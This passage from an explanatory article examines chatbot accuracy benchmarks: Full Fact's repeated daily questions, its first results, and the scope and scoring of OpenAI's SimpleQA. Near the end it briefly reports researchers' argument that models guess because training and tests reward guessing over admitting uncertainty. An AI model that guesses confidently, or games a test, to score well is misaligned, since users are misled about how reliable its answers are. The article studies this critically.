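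The charity then started a permanent benchmark. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria: factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy. To be consistent, a chatbot has to give materially the same answer from day to day and when users word the question differently.

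Full Fact published its first results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026, after ten weeks of daily questions. Staff marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits.

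Asking the same questions every day finds errors that a single round would usually miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in fifty, a tester who asks once will probably see a correct answer, but a tester who asks on 70 days has about a three-in-four chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.76). Daily repetition creates a lot of marking, which is presumably why the first report covers only 22 questions. The questions are all for a British audience, and Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

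Full Fact doesn't name a funder on the project's page, so its benchmark is a weak test of whether funders' priorities determine what gets measured. Full Fact is a charity that asks the public for donations. If those donations cover the work, this is a rare case of people who rely on chatbots paying, indirectly, to have them checked. If a foundation or a technology company pays, the explanation would be different. The benchmark would be useful to many people besides its funder. Full Fact cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and summaries of that kind did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

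### What developers test themselves

AI companies also pay for tests of factual accuracy, so some everyday mistakes do get counted. The best known of these tests is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It contains 4,326 short questions, each with one clear answer, and a language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI has a commercial reason to fund this work, since customers may leave a chatbot that makes things up.

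SimpleQA measures a real weakness, but it covers few of the mistakes the broadcasters found. Of their five criteria, it tests only accuracy, and only for fixed facts. OpenAI chose questions whose answers should not change over time so that the answer key would stay valid, which rules out asking who the pope is, how many people have died in a recent earthquake or what benefits someone can claim this year. The test also doesn't check whether a cited article supports the answer, although sourcing was the most common serious problem in the broadcasters' study.

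The broadcasters started from what their audiences had asked, while OpenAI wanted questions that would be difficult for its models, so many SimpleQA questions are about obscure details, such as who won a minor award in a particular year. A model could therefore improve greatly on SimpleQA without getting better at the questions people ask most, or do badly on it and still serve most users well.

Ease of scoring probably explains these limits better than any wish to avoid embarrassing results. Short, unchanging answers are easy to mark thousands of times, while someone has to check answers about the news against that day's reporting. Developers could pay for that work, and the EBU has asked them to publish their results regularly for each language and market. They have more reason to pay for it than most, since they lose customers over wrong answers, but only over the ones users notice.

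How developers summarise the scores matters too. Two models that each answer 40% of the questions correctly get the same accuracy score, even if one gets the rest wrong and the other declines to answer them. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, so developers can choose to report a score that penalises wrong answers. In the news studies, the four assistants refused to answer 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and only 0.5% in the international one, although about a fifth of their answers still had serious accuracy problems.
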